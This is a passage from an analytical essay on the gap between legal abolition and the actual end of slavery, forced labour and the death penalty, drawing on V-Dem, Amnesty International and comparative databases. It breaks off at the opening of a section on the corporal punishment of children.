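The closest thing to a later count is *A Survey of Slavery & the Slave Trade*, from Cardozo School of Law. Law students compiled the statutes of the International Criminal Court's member states for it between 2020 and 2024. Of the 33 African members, 17 had some prohibition of slavery in their penal codes, and Tunisia had one in a separate act. That is 55%, compared with 51% in the worldwide count of 2020. Schwarz and Allain had found criminal laws to be more common in Africa than in any other region, so the newer figure is not evidence that the world total has risen much. If criminalisation is the end point, about half of all countries have still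 not reached it, more than three centuries after the Germantown protest.

### Scoring what people did

In *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor*, Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser (2026) of the research site Our World in Data tried to date the end of slavery and forced labour in practice. They started from surveys by the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which asks about 3,500 country experts how free adults are from servitude and other forced labour, with separate questions for men and women. Forced labour here includes labour camps but not conscription or staying in a bad job because one needs the money. The experts answer on a scale from 0 to 4, and V-Dem combines their ratings with a statistical model that accounts for uncertainty and differences between experts.

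| V-Dem score | What it means | Large-scale forced labour? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Widespread, and the state accepts or even organizes it | Yes |
| 1 | Substantial; the state opposes it officially but cannot or will not contain it | Yes |
| 2 | Not widespread; authorities usually oppose it, or tolerate it only in some areas or social groups | No |
| 3 | Infrequent, and only in the criminal underground | No |
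| 4 | Virtually non-existent | No |

Herre and colleagues chose the cutoff for "large-scale" in the last column because V-Dem does not specify one. They count a country as having large-scale forced labour if its combined score is 0 or 1 for either men or women.

V-Dem's data gave an end year for 112 countries. Another 62 were missing from the data for part of the period, often because they were not yet independent. For 39 of these, Herre and colleagues used the end year of a state that had governed the same territory, so Belarus gets the Soviet Union's year of 1954. They filled in the remaining 23 by hand from other sources. Where those sources were unclear or conflicted, the researchers assumed that large-scale forced labour had lasted until V-Dem's coverage began.

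Using a predecessor state's data can hide much local variation. Our World in Data's *Human rights index* (2026) uses a similar method and gives Bangladesh Pakistan's scores for 1947 to 1970 and India's scores before that. Bangladesh's score for 1850 is therefore an expert's judgment of India as a whole rather than of eastern Bengal in particular.

According to figures quoted on the website Human Progress, almost 100 countries still had large-scale forced labour at the end of the Second World War, 31 had it in 1975, and nine had it in 2024. Only nine countries had been continuously free of it since the late eighteenth century.

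The decline has slowed since 1975. About 69 countries left the list in the first 30 years and 22 in the next 49, so the number leaving per year fell by about four-fifths. But fewer countries remained on the list, and the net hazard rate implied by the counts (the share of remaining countries leaving each year) fell by only about a third, from about 3.9% to about 2.5%. Both rates treat countries as separate cases. If all 15 successor states of the Soviet Union share the 1954 date, one government's decision accounts for up to 15 of the 69 departures.

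Comparison with Gapminder's figure for 1950 implies that, even after allowing for the 20 or so countries that only Gapminder covers, at least a dozen countries had neither a ban nor large-scale forced labour. In those countries the practice ended, or at least shrank a great deal, before any law that Gapminder recognises.

China is the most important disputed case. The cutoff dates the end of large-scale forced labour there to 1979, after Mao's death weakened the camp system. Herre and colleagues accept that one could reasonably argue it continues, given reports that the government forces Uyghurs and other minorities to work. A score of 2 covers forced labour confined to particular groups, however large. There are more than ten million Uyghurs, about three times the population of Eritrea. Including every country with a score of 2 does not remove the long decline, according to Herre and colleagues,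 but it could change the date for China.

Nigeria's date of 1913 is weaker because it is just the year before V-Dem's coverage starts. Herre and colleagues call this assumption conservative because it places the end as late as possible without contradicting V-Dem. But the colonial government did not free the last people with slave status in northern Nigeria until 1936, and it conscripted some 100,000 men for the tin mines during the Second World War. If V-Dem's experts rated the years after 1914 too leniently, the assumption does not correct for that.

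Expert scores are also not fully independent of the law. An expert on the United States knows when the Thirteenth Amendment passed and will probably lower their estimate of forced labour for that year. Herre and colleagues defend their cutoff partly on the grounds that it puts the American end date at the close of the Civil War and the Soviet one at the end of the Gulag camp system. That makes the cutoff plausible, but it makes both dates weaker evidence about how well the laws worked.

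### Subtracting one date from the other

The table shows the enforcement gap for seven countries, calculated from these two kinds of date. The practice dates come from Herre and colleagues. The law dates are the usual ones for domestic abolition, except for Russia and Belarus, where they mark the end of serfdom.

| Country | Law | End of large-scale forced labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
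| United States | 1865 | 1865 | 0 |
| Russia | 1861 | 1954 | 93 |
| Belarus | 1861 | 1954 | 93 |
| China | 1910 | 1979 | 69 |
| Nigeria | 1936 | 1913 | −23 |
| Afghanistan | 1923 | Not by 2024 | More than 101 |
| North Korea | 1894 | Not by 2024 | More than 130 |

Hardly any of these figures measures how long a practice survived its own ban. The tsar freed Russia's serfs in 1861, and the Gulag filled up from 1928 onwards, as Literary Hub's *Reckoning with the Slave Empires of WWII* recounts. The 93 years therefore run from the end of serfdom to the end of the Gulag, and 67 of them passed before the camps began to fill. Belarus is not a separate case, because both of its dates are Russia's. The Chinese law of 1910 dealt with household slavery and the sale of people, and had little to do with Mao's camps.

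Korea's reformers abolished hereditary slavery in 1894, before the North Korean state was founded in 1948. Counting from 1948, North Korea's gap between legal abolition and the end of the practice is more than 76 years, but under Gapminder's rule the country has no law date. Nigeria's gap is negative because the 1936 ordinance came after the assumed end of the practice. Counting instead from the 1901 proclamation, which freed children born in the north from then on, the gap is 12 years.

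It is more informative to follow one practice in one place and see what happened to the same workers and employers after the ban. Brazil, Mauritania, India and the American South have records long enough for this, and their laws failed for different reasons.

### Brazil and the illegal slave trade

In an 1826 treaty, Brazil promised Britain that it would stop importing slaves, in return for British help in securing its independence. The law of 7 November 1831 declared that any African brought into the country from then on was free. Brazilians still describe something done for show as *para inglês ver* ("for the English to see"), a phrase that popular accounts trace to this law.

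Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831. Imports dropped sharply in the early 1830s, partly because traders had rushed people in before the deadline. Then coffee planting expanded, planters wanted more workers, and from the late 1830s governments openly tolerated the smuggling. Traders landed roughly three quarters of a million Africans in Brazil after the ban. All of them were legally free, but masters held many of them and their children as slaves until general abolition in 1888, 57 years after the ban.

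In 1845 Britain authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to do so. Brazil's parliament passed a second ban that September. British officials estimated that imports fell from about 54,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. The University of Idaho's *Emancipation timeline* dates the end of the trade to 1851, so the enforcement gap for the 1831 ban was about 20 years. Historians disagree about how much of the decline was due to the warships. Brazilian politicians had their own reasons to end the trade, including a fear of slave revolts, but it is hard to believe that the second ban followed the naval raids by coincidence.

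The second law was also easier to enforce. It sent accused traders to naval courts, where local juries could not acquit their neighbours, but left the planters who had bought the slaves to the ordinary courts. The government in effect chose to prosecute a few merchants and leave the much more powerful planters alone.

Brazil was the largest market for illegally traded slaves, but traders also took more than half a million people to Cuba after Spain's ban came into force in 1820. The University of Idaho's timeline dates the end of the Cuban trade to 1862, 42 years after the ban. The SlaveVoyages database, which historians have built from shipping records, puts the whole Atlantic trade at about 12.5 million people taken from Africa. Nearly two million of them were taken after 1825, almost two decades after Britain and the United States had banned the trade, although shipments to Brazil were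 legal until 1830.

According to Macmillan's *The Abolition of Slavery*, the British navy patrolled the West African coast throughout this period, took the captives it found to Freetown, in what is now Sierra Leone, and released them there. It freed about 150,000 people in half a century, less than a tenth of the number shipped after 1825 alone. The patrols presumably deterred some voyages, but smuggling was profitable as long as planters in Brazil and Cuba could buy slaves and keep them.

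### Mauritania's repeated abolitions

In Mauritania, slavery mostly passes from mother to child, and there was no import trade for a navy to stop. France banned slavery there in 1905, in a decree covering its West African colonies, but colonial officials depended on the slaveholding elite and seldom enforced the ban. The independent government abolished slavery again in 1981, in a decree that promised compensation to the owners and provided no means of prosecuting them.

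Parliament made slaveholding a crime in 2007, 102 years after the French decree and 26 after the Mauritanian one, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Anti-Slavery International's *UPR submission on Mauritania 2015* (2015) criticizes the authorities for failing to apply the act. Shahinian's report to the UN, *Follow-up mission to Mauritania* (2014), also found few prosecutions. In the first conviction, in 2011, the court sentenced the slaveholder to two years, although the legal minimum was five.

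A 2015 law in Mauritania doubled the maximum prison sentence to 20 years and set up special tribunals, according to the United Nations' *Mauritanian new anti-slavery law* (2015). Urmila Bhoola, then the UN's expert on slavery, welcomed the law but warned that it would need "full implementation". Her successor, Obokata, visited the country for ten days in May 2022. In *Visit to Mauritania* (2023), he judged that the law had closed many of the earlier gaps and that people now discussed slavery more openly. He also concluded, in remarks quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *Mauritania*, that people still inherited slave status within all the major ethnic groups.

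On 13 August 2026, a Mauritanian court sentenced three members of an abolitionist group to four years in prison for denouncing the alleged enslavement of a young girl, Fethi (2026) reports in *Mauritanie : Une affaire d’esclavage présumé se retourne contre trois militants de l’IRA*. Ten days later, Mauritania's national human rights commission said that ending slavery would take prevention as well as legislation, according to Sahara Media's *حقوق الإنسان* (2026).

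When Obokata visited in 2022, the enforcement gap was at least 41 years counting from 1981, or at least 117 counting from 1905. Conviction numbers can't show how much slavery remains, because there would be few convictions whether slavery had ended or the police were unwilling to act. But Mauritania tightened its law three times after 1981, which it probably would not have done if the 1981 decree had worked.

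### From slavery to debt in India

The British emancipation act of 1833 did not apply to the territories of the East India Company, which governed much of India. By one contemporary estimate, eight or nine million people were enslaved there, about ten times as many as the act freed elsewhere. The company abolished slavery ten years later with Act V of 1843, listed in Connexions' *Abolition of slavery timeline*.

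The Indian Slavery Act of 1843 required courts and officials to stop recognising anyone's claim to own a person. It did not require masters to tell their slaves about the change, and it set no penalty for keeping them. British officials had worried that a stronger law would antagonise the landowners whose taxes they collected. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 made buying and selling slaves a crime.

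Landowners could hold workers by debt instead. A labourer would take an advance for food or a wedding and promise to work until it was paid off. Wages were so low, or interest so high, that the debt never shrank, and the labourer's children inherited it. Courts would no longer return a runaway slave, but they would enforce a contract. Under an act of 1859, which remained in force until the 1920s, a magistrate could jail a worker who took an advance and then left.

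Debt bondage existed long before 1843, so abolition did not create it. In many districts the same low-caste families probably went on working for the same landlords under a new name. The number is unknown because officials stopped recording slaves once slavery lost legal recognition.

India banned bonded labour in 1976, 133 years after Act V. The law freed the labourers, cancelled their debts and made employers liable to up to three years in prison. It suited the problem much better than Act V had, but a survey in ten states two years later still estimated that there were 2.6 million bonded farm workers. The Week's *The international problem of modern slavery* cites estimates that millions of people in South Asia are still paying off their ancestors' debts. The gap between legal abolition and the actual end of slavery is therefore at least 133 years if debt bondage counts as slavery, and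 could be fairly short if it doesn't.

Sugar planters overseas found another substitute in Indian workers on indenture contracts, usually for five years. The authorities banned this system in 1839 and allowed it again in 1842, so it resumed before slavery lost its legal status in India.

### Convicts and debtors in the American South

The Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime". Southern legislatures soon passed laws that were very easy to break. Under vagrancy laws, a Black man who could not show that he had a job could be arrested and fined. If he couldn't pay, the county or state could rent him out to a mine or plantation, a practice known as convict leasing. Employers did not own the workers they leased, so they lost little if one died.

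Other employers forced people to work off debts, as in India. Congress outlawed this practice, called peonage, in 1867, but states evaded the ban with laws that treated taking an advance and then quitting as fraud. In 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law of this kind, which worked much like the Indian act of 1859. Alabama was also the last state to end convict leasing, in 1928. In December 1941 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to pursue involuntary servitude more seriously, whether or not they could prove a debt.

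The American gap is therefore 0 years by the V-Dem cutoff, 63 if it runs to the end of convict leasing, and 76 if it runs to the 1941 order. The figures differ because a score of 2 allows for forced labour that authorities tolerate in some areas or among some groups, which fairly describes the United States in 1900. In Alabama, though, the authorities arranged the forced labour themselves and earned money from it, so a scorer who looked only at Alabama might well have chosen 0 or 1.

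Treating emancipation as the end of American slavery is easier to defend if the measure is the number of people held. Almost four million people were slaves in the United States in 1860, and states never leased out nearly that many convicts. The number held for debt is unknown. Most freed people could marry legally, keep their children and move away, even if they stayed very poor. Emancipation ended most of the practice at once, and the remainder lasted for two or three generations.

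The online *Emancipation chronology* notes that some Aboriginal people in Australia were also still subject to enslavement in the 1970s, roughly 140 years after the British act that should have covered them. National averages are especially likely to miss this forced labour because the victims belonged to a small minority and often lived on remote cattle stations.

### How many people are in slavery now

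The ILO (2023), together with the campaigning organization Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, estimated that 49.6 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population, were in modern slavery in 2021. About 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages.

The ILO earlier estimated that at least 12.3 million people were in forced labour, according to Scientific American. The newer total is about four times as large, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The older one left out forced marriage, and the ILO intended it as a minimum based on reported cases, while the newer one relies heavily on household surveys. The estimate for forced labour alone more than doubled, but better counting could explain that as easily as a real increase.

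Walk Free's *Global findings* covers 160 countries and ranks North Korea, Eritrea and Mauritania as the three worst. Critics have attacked these national figures far more than the world total. The lawyer Anne Gallagher, among others, argued that the index extrapolated from surveys in a limited number of countries to many without surveys, and that outsiders could not check the results. North Korea is an obvious example, since researchers cannot survey households there. The estimates for Mauritania also vary suspiciously, from about 156,000 people in slavery in the 2014 edition to 43,000 in 2016 and 149,000 in 2023. Changes in method are a much more likely explanation than real changes in the number of people enslaved.

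Walk Free's *Global Slavery Index* also found forced labour imposed by the state in 17 countries. This count isn't directly comparable with the nine countries in the V-Dem series, because Walk Free asked whether the state imposed any forced labour at all, while V-Dem's experts judged how common it was. More than half of the state-imposed forced labour Walk Free counts is abuse of compulsory prison labour, which is why the United States is on the list. *US among 17 countries that practice forced labor* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) gives American prisoners' average pay as 52 cents an hour before tax. The American Civil Liberties Union traces the system to the exception in the Thirteenth Amendment. Defenders of the system reply that compulsory work is constitutional, offsets the cost of prisons and prepares people for jobs.

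The legal scholar Janie Chuang has criticised the tendency to classify more kinds of exploitation as slavery, which she calls "exploitation creep". Her concern is with the law, but the same tendency affects how reform is measured. In 1688 the Germantown Quakers protested against buying and selling people, which most countries ended long ago. Few people at the time would have called forced marriage slavery. If the definition keeps expanding, the measured end date of slavery moves later even when every practice it covers is becoming rarer.

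## Cross-national records of death penalty abolition since Beccaria

Courts order most executions and governments usually announce them, so the end of capital punishment is easier to date than the end of forced labour. The argument against it is usually dated to 1764, when Cesare Beccaria published *On Crimes and Punishments*. Venezuela abolished the death penalty for all crimes 99 years later and has never brought it back. By the end of 2025, 113 of the world's 199 countries had abolished it completely, more than half of them in 1995 or later.

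### Beccaria's argument and the first abolitions

Beccaria argued that the state had no right to kill its citizens and did not need to. In his view, people who form a society give up only as much freedom as the others require, and nobody would agree to give up their life. He added that people have no right to kill themselves and so cannot hand that right to a government. He thought execution was unnecessary as a deterrent because it is over in minutes and often leaves the crowd pitying the person who dies, while a convict at hard labour is a warning for decades. He also thought it absurd for laws that forbid killing to order a public killing.

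Beccaria would still have allowed a government to execute a prisoner who was powerful enough to endanger the state even from a cell, or to execute someone if nothing else would deter others. The second exception makes much of his case depend on evidence, since a defender of hanging could accept his reasoning and reply that hanging does deter. In 1797 Immanuel Kant called Beccaria's argument from consent sophistry, arguing that courts punish people for choosing to commit a crime, whether or not they agreed to the penalty.

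Criticism of the death penalty was barely organized in 1764, when Beccaria published his book. He belonged to a circle in Milan that met regularly and published a journal, but it did not campaign against executions in particular. The count could also start earlier. John Bellers, an English Quaker, proposed abolition in 1699, and Empress Elizabeth of Russia stopped executions for ordinary crimes in the 1740s, an example Beccaria cited. But Beccaria's book soon appeared in French and English, and several European rulers read it, so it is a more useful starting point than a proposal few people noticed.

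Peter Leopold, Grand Duke of Tuscany, abolished the death penalty there in November 1786, 22 years after Beccaria's book. Tuscany had carried out no executions since 1769, so the practice ended 17 years before the law changed. As an absolute ruler, he could act this fast because he had no parliament to persuade. He could also reverse the law himself, and in 1790 he restored the penalty for some crimes. Tuscany later became part of Italy, so lists of present-day countries leave it out.

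Venezuela was the first country to abolish the death penalty for all crimes and never reintroduce it, though reference works usually name it as the first to abolish it for all crimes, lasting or not. Anckar and Denk point out in *Introducing comparative death penalty database (CDPD)* that Peru had done so in 1856, and that Colombia did so in 1863, the same year as Venezuela. Both countries later reintroduced it. A list of current laws gives Colombia's date as 1910 and shows no full abolition for Peru, which is another form of selection on success.

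### Three waves

Amnesty International's *Abolitionist and Retentionist Countries as of December 2022* (2023) lists six present-day countries that abolished the death penalty for all crimes before 1914: Venezuela, San Marino, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Uruguay and Colombia. Amnesty, a human rights organization, has campaigned against the death penalty since 1977. Portugal (1867), the Netherlands (1870) and Norway (1905) abolished it for ordinary crimes but kept it for exceptional cases such as military crimes or treason in wartime. Only Panama and Iceland abolished it for all crimes between 1914 and 1945.

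The second wave came in Western Europe after the Second World War. Italy, Finland and Austria abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes between 1947 and 1950, and West Germany abolished it for all crimes in 1949. Full abolition was still rare elsewhere in the region. By Amnesty's dates, 17 countries worldwide had fully abolished the death penalty by the end of 1977, although its own figure for that year is 16. The difference is probably Niue, a self-governing Pacific island in association with New Zealand. The 17 do not include West Germany because Amnesty lists Germany under 1987, the year East Germany abolished the penalty.

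Abolition then sped up. Sixteen countries finished abolishing the death penalty between 1978 and 1988, and 40 did so between 1989 and 1999, as communist governments fell. Seventeen of those 40 were in eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union. Romania shot its deposed dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, on 25 December 1989 and abolished the death penalty within about two weeks. African countries also abolished it in these years, including Mozambique, Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe in 1990, Angola in 1992 and South Africa by 1997. Another 23 countries followed between 2000 and 2009, but only nine between 2010 and 2019.

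Abolition dates miss reforms that reduce the number of crimes punishable by death. According to HumanProgress' *Capital Punishment Plummets*, Britain cut its capital offences from 222 to 4 in the first half of the nineteenth century, though the number did not reach four until 1861. By 1850, shoplifters no longer risked hanging, but Amnesty dates Britain's full abolition to 1998. For most of the people Britain would once have hanged, the death penalty ended more than a century before that date.

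### How the database classifies countries

Anckar and Denk built the Comparative Death Penalty Database because most earlier statistical studies covered no years before the 1950s. It covers 206 countries from 1800, or from independence, to 2022. It records each country's status on 31 December of each year, for a total of 19,204 country-years. The database counts only executions that follow a judicial process, so it leaves out massacres and political murders.

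The five categories form a scale:

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Abolitionist for all crimes | No law provides for the death penalty |
| Abolitionist for ordinary crimes | The penalty remains for exceptional crimes, with no execution in the past ten years |
| Abolitionist for ordinary crimes, but used | The penalty remains for exceptional crimes, with an execution in the past ten years |
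| De facto abolitionist | The penalty remains for ordinary crimes, with no execution for at least ten years |
| Retentionist | The penalty remains for ordinary crimes, with an execution in the past ten years |

Amnesty uses four categories, because it doesn't separate countries that still execute people for exceptional crimes from those that don't. Its test for de facto abolition is also different. A country must have gone ten years without an execution, and either Amnesty must believe that the country has a policy or settled practice of not executing people, or the country must have made an international commitment not to. Anckar and Denk ignore such commitments, because no treaty required full abolition until 1989 and their rule also has to apply to years as early as 1850.

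New states were harder to classify. If a colony's last execution took place five years before independence, the foreign government that ordered it may have been harsher or more lenient than the local population would have been. The database counts a new state as de facto abolitionist only if more than ten years had passed since the last execution on its territory and it then went ten more years without one. This strict test uses information from after the date in question, but it avoids crediting a new government with restraint it has not yet had a chance to show.

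The database counts a federal country as abolitionist only if the death penalty is illegal everywhere in it. Queensland abolished the penalty in 1922, but it was not illegal throughout Australia until 1985. Michigan abolished it for murder in the 1840s, but the United States is still classed as retentionist. The rule is reasonable for comparing national governments, but it leaves out nearly 180 years of abolition in Michigan.

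Across the whole period, countries changed status 370 times, moving towards abolition 285 times (77%) and away from it 85 times. Only 113 of the changes ended in full abolition, of which 43 came directly from retention, 36 from de facto abolition and 34 from abolition for ordinary crimes. So about three in five moves to full abolition followed an intermediate stage, which often lasted decades.

Amnesty also counts 113 fully abolitionist countries at the end of 2025, but the match is a coincidence. The database counts changes of status, so a country that abolished the death penalty twice can appear twice, and a state founded without the death penalty has no change to record.

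The early entries are less reliable than the later ones. Anckar and Denk had trouble establishing even the formal law in parts of Latin America. Venezuela, for example, had 20 constitutions between 1811 and 1936. They found it hardest to tell de facto abolition from retention, since that requires knowing whether anyone was executed in a given decade. Data are also missing for some states that merged into Germany and Italy. The long-run trend is clear despite these problems, but the exact number of changes before 1900 is probably uncertain.

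### The break in 1978

Mathias (2013), in *Individual Sacrality, Human Rights, and Abolition of the Death Penalty*, used the number of new abolitions in each year from 1863 to 2007 to test whether the pace of abolition jumped at a particular moment. Mathias counted full abolition, abolition for ordinary crimes and de facto abolition together, and took steps to avoid counting a country twice.

A changepoint model assumes that events happen at one rate up to some unknown year and at another rate afterwards. Mathias gave each of the 145 years the same initial chance of being the break. The model compares how well different break years fit the counts. A break in 1920 would fit badly because it would group the quiet 1930s with the busy 1990s, and so would a break in 1995, which would group the rush of 1990 with the nineteenth century. The model gives a probability for each year, which shows how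 uncertain the date is.

Mathias estimated that the break in the abolition rate came in 1978, with a 95% interval from 1976 to 1979. The average rate rose sixteenfold, from 0.22 abolitions a year before the break to 3.56 after it. Mathias also tried models with two and three breaks, but the data best supported a single one. The model included a yearly count of new human rights documents and organizations, a possible factor in the reform's spread.

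The date is less exact than the narrow interval suggests. A country that quietly stops executing people is classified as de facto abolitionist only ten years later, so some abolitions dated to the late 1970s probably reflect decisions from the late 1960s. Amnesty also began its worldwide campaign in 1977, and its monitoring may have made countries easier to classify.

The dates of full abolition provide a check on the apparent break in 1978, because they depend on laws and not on monitoring of executions. Eight countries, excluding Niue, completed abolition in the 32 years from 1946 to 1977, and 11 did so in the five years from 1978 to 1982. Four of the 11 were newly independent Pacific island states (Tuvalu, Solomon Islands, Kiribati and Vanuatu), but the other seven were still a much faster pace. The break was therefore probably real, even if 1978 is only approximately right.

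### Abolitions per remaining country

Amnesty's counts of fully abolitionist countries, 16 in 1977 and 113 at the end of 2025, give a simple estimate of how the pace of abolition changed. From 1863 to 1977, 16 countries abolished the death penalty in 115 years, or about 0.14 a year. Another 97 did so in the next 48 years, or about 2 a year, more than 14 times the earlier rate.

Some of that increase happened because there were more countries. Dozens of colonies became independent after 1945, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia later broke up into more than 20 states. Dividing by the number of countries that had not yet fully abolished the penalty gives a hazard rate, which is a fairer comparison. Amnesty International (2007) counted 88 fully abolitionist countries out of 197 at the start of 2007. *Abolitionist and Retentionist Countries as of 19 December 2016* (Amnesty International, 2016)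 lists 104 out of 198. The averages in the first two rows of the table are rough estimates.

| Period | Net new fully abolitionist countries | Per year | Average number of countries left | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–1977 | 16 | 0.14 | about 65 | 0.2% |
| 1978–2006 | 72 | 2.5 | about 130 | 1.9% |
| 2007–2016 | 16 | 1.6 | about 100 | 1.6% |
| 2017–2025 | 9 | 1.0 | 90 | 1.1% |

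From 1978 to 2025, the hazard rate was about 1.7% a year, roughly eight times the earlier rate. If the true average number of countries in the first period was between 50 and 80, the rate rose between sixfold and tenfold. The growing number of states therefore explains a large part of the fourteenfold increase, but far from all of it. Similarly, Mathias found that adding the number of countries that had not yet abolished the death penalty did not change the results of the changepoint model.

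The table also suggests a slowdown since 2006. Abolitions per year fell partly because fewer countries are left, but the hazard rate has dropped too. The last period had only nine abolitions, so its hazard rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the fall from 1.6% to 1.1% could easily be chance. The fall from 1.9% to 1.1% is less likely to be. Motazedi (2026), in *Amnesty International Global Report (2025)*, notes that no country abolished the death penalty in 2025. The remaining countries may also be more resistant to abolition, since most of those that found it easy have already done it.

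At a constant abolition rate of 1.1% a year, it would take about 63 years for half of the 86 remaining countries to abolish the death penalty completely, compared with about 36 years at 1.9%.

### Executions that ended before the law

Countries that had fully abolished the death penalty became a majority of the world's countries in 2015, so the median lag from Beccaria's book to full abolition is about 251 years, counting the countries that still have the penalty.

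Individual countries vary a great deal, and it also matters whether the count stops at the last execution or at the law.

| Country | Last execution | Full abolition | Years from 1764 to last execution | Years from 1764 to full abolition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1830 | 1928 | 66 | 164 | 98 |
| Sweden | 1910 | 1972 | 146 | 208 | 62 |
| Netherlands | 1952 | 1982 | 188 | 218 | 30 |
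| France | 1977 | 1981 | 213 | 217 | 4 |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1997 | 227 | 233 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 1964 | 1998 | 200 | 234 | 34 |
| Mexico | 1961 | 2005 | 197 | 241 | 44 |
| Chad | 2015 | 2020 | 251 | 256 | 5 |

As with Brazil and slavery, a common starting date is a poor guide to how long a country's own reformers needed. Chad's lag is 256 years counted from Beccaria, but no campaign there lasted that long. Counting from Amnesty's 1977 campaign would give Britain a lag of 21 years instead of 234.

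Most governments stopped executing people long before they abolished the death penalty in law, as the last column shows. The enforcement gap for slavery ran the other way, since Brazil's planters went on buying Africans after the law forbade it. Amnesty gives the dates of the last execution and of legal abolition for 79 fully abolitionist countries. The median gap is 20 years, and in 52 of the countries it is ten years or more. Of the 27 countries with shorter gaps, 14 are in eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, where a change of regime could end both the executions and the law within a few years.

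The median of 20 years is too low because it leaves out countries that have stopped executing people but haven't fully abolished the death penalty in law. Amnesty listed 32 of these at the end of 2022, including countries that had abolished it only for ordinary crimes or only in practice. The Maldives, for example, last executed someone in 1954. Adding the 32 as right-censored cases and applying the Kaplan–Meier method raises the median to about 34 years. Even that may be low, since Amnesty classes some countries as retentionist although they haven't executed anyone for decades.

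A long gap between a country's last execution and abolition does not always reflect a moral decision. Liechtenstein's gap was 202 years, but a country with so few people can go generations without a capital case. The recorded dates can also be misleading. Amnesty gives 1849 as the date of Portugal's last known execution, 127 years before full abolition, but the Portuguese army executed one of its own soldiers in the First World War, which shortens the gap to about 60 years.

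Abolishing the death penalty for ordinary crimes did not always end executions. The Netherlands did so in 1870, then executed war criminals and collaborators after the Second World War, as did Norway and Denmark after their own abolitions. Israel abolished it for ordinary crimes in 1954 and hanged Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in 1962. In all four countries, the practice continued after the first abolition law, though the number of people executed was small compared with the period before it.

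### More executions in few countries

Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) counts 145 countries as abolitionist at the end of 2025. Of these, 113 had abolished the death penalty for all crimes, nine for ordinary crimes and 23 in practice. The other 54 countries retained it, but only 17 countries are known to have executed anyone that year. Amnesty has recorded executions in 20 or fewer countries every year since 2018.

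Amnesty also recorded 2,707 executions in 2025, 78% more than in 2024 and the most since 1981, when it recorded 3,191. Iran carried out at least 2,159 of them, more than twice its 2024 total, and Saudi Arabia at least 356. Together the two countries accounted for 93% of the total. Excluding Iran, the world total barely changed, from 546 in 2024 to 548 in 2025, because increases in some countries offset decreases in others. Executions in the United States rose from 25 to 47, while the number Amnesty could confirm in Iraq fell sharply.

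Both trends can hold because a count of countries gives each one equal weight, while the number of executions depends mostly on the few governments that carry out the most. If Iran abolished the death penalty, the number of abolitionist countries would rise by one, but recorded executions would fall by four-fifths. Abolition usually has no immediate effect on the number of executions, however, because most countries stop executing people long before they change the law.

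A 2023 blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law criticizes optimistic forecasts of worldwide abolition for counting all states equally, regardless of population. Nearly half of humanity lives in six countries on Amnesty's retentionist list: China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria. Measured by population, abolition is much less advanced than the figure of 145 countries suggests. But only China and the United States, of these six, are known to have carried out executions in 2025, so living in a retentionist country is also a poor measure of a person's risk of execution.

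In another respect, Amnesty's count makes abolition look less advanced than it is. The United States has been the only country in the Americas to execute anyone for 17 years running, yet Amnesty lists 12 others in the region as retentionist. It also lists 11 in sub-Saharan Africa, where only five countries are known to have carried out executions in the past decade. Under the ten-year rule alone, at least 18 of the 54 retentionist countries would count as de facto abolitionist. Lebanon, which has executed no one since January 2004, would be the 19th. That would leave at most 35 countries that have kept the penalty and used it in the past decade.

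The number of executions is also uncertain, mainly because of China. Amnesty's total excludes the thousands of people it believes China executes each year, because the Chinese government treats the figures as a state secret. Amnesty also could not find credible minimum figures for North Korea or Vietnam. The recorded total rose by 1,189 in 2025, but an unrecorded fall of that size in China would cancel out the increase, so nobody can be sure that more people were executed worldwide than in 2024. The increase in Iran is much better established.

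Amnesty attributes the executions to governments' desire to project power and appear tough on crime, especially where they were also suppressing dissent. Of the recorded executions, 1,257, or nearly half, were for drug offences. This suggests that the number of executions changes quickly with politics in a few countries, whereas the number of abolitionist countries reflects legal changes that accumulated over 160 years. A surge in one country is weak evidence that the long trend has reversed, but it matters greatly to the people at risk, and a forecast based only on the number of abolitionist countries would have missed it.

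On 11 August 2026, Lebanon's parliament voted to abolish the death penalty, according to ABC News' *Lebanon abolishes death penalty in landmark parliament vote* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah votes against death penalty abolition in Lebanese parliament* noted that the bill still had to go to the cabinet and the president. By October, the European Union and the Council of Europe were treating abolition as complete in a joint statement, EEAS's *European and World Day against the Death Penalty, 10 October 2026* (2026). Lebanon's abolition came 22 years after its last execution, close to the median for countries that have abolished the death penalty, and 262 years after Beccaria's 1764 treatise.

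Israel moved away from abolition in March, when its parliament passed a death penalty law for terrorism. On 20 October, all 71 members of Burkina Faso's legislature voted to restore the death penalty for crimes including terrorism, espionage and treason, according to the Associated Press's *Burkina Faso's parliament unanimously votes to reinstate the death penalty* (2026). The country had abolished it for ordinary crimes in 2018, and its last known execution was in 1988. It is not yet known whether the new law will lead to executions.

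Sierra Leone has made a similar reversal harder. Arthur (2026), in *Sierra Leone commits itself to never resume executions*, reports that on 24 November the country formally adopted the UN protocol on abolition, five years after abolishing the death penalty at home. The protocol requires its members to abolish the penalty, though when joining they can reserve the right to use it in wartime.

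## Bans and household surveys: corporal punishment of children

Ending the corporal punishment of children, unlike ending executions, means changing what millions of parents do at home. Seventy states have passed full bans, starting with Sweden in 1979. Swedish parents now hit their children far less than parents did in the 1960s, but much of that decline came before the ban. Other countries that passed bans also tended to have less hitting beforehand.

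### The cane in English schools

The Roman teacher Quintilian condemned the flogging of pupils in about 95 CE. In England, an anonymous pamphlet called *The Children's Petition* asked Parliament in 1669 to restrain schoolmasters who flogged. It was written in the pupils' name, presumably by an adult. In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), the philosopher John Locke argued that beating makes children fear pain without teaching them to want to behave well, but he still allowed it for obstinate disobedience.

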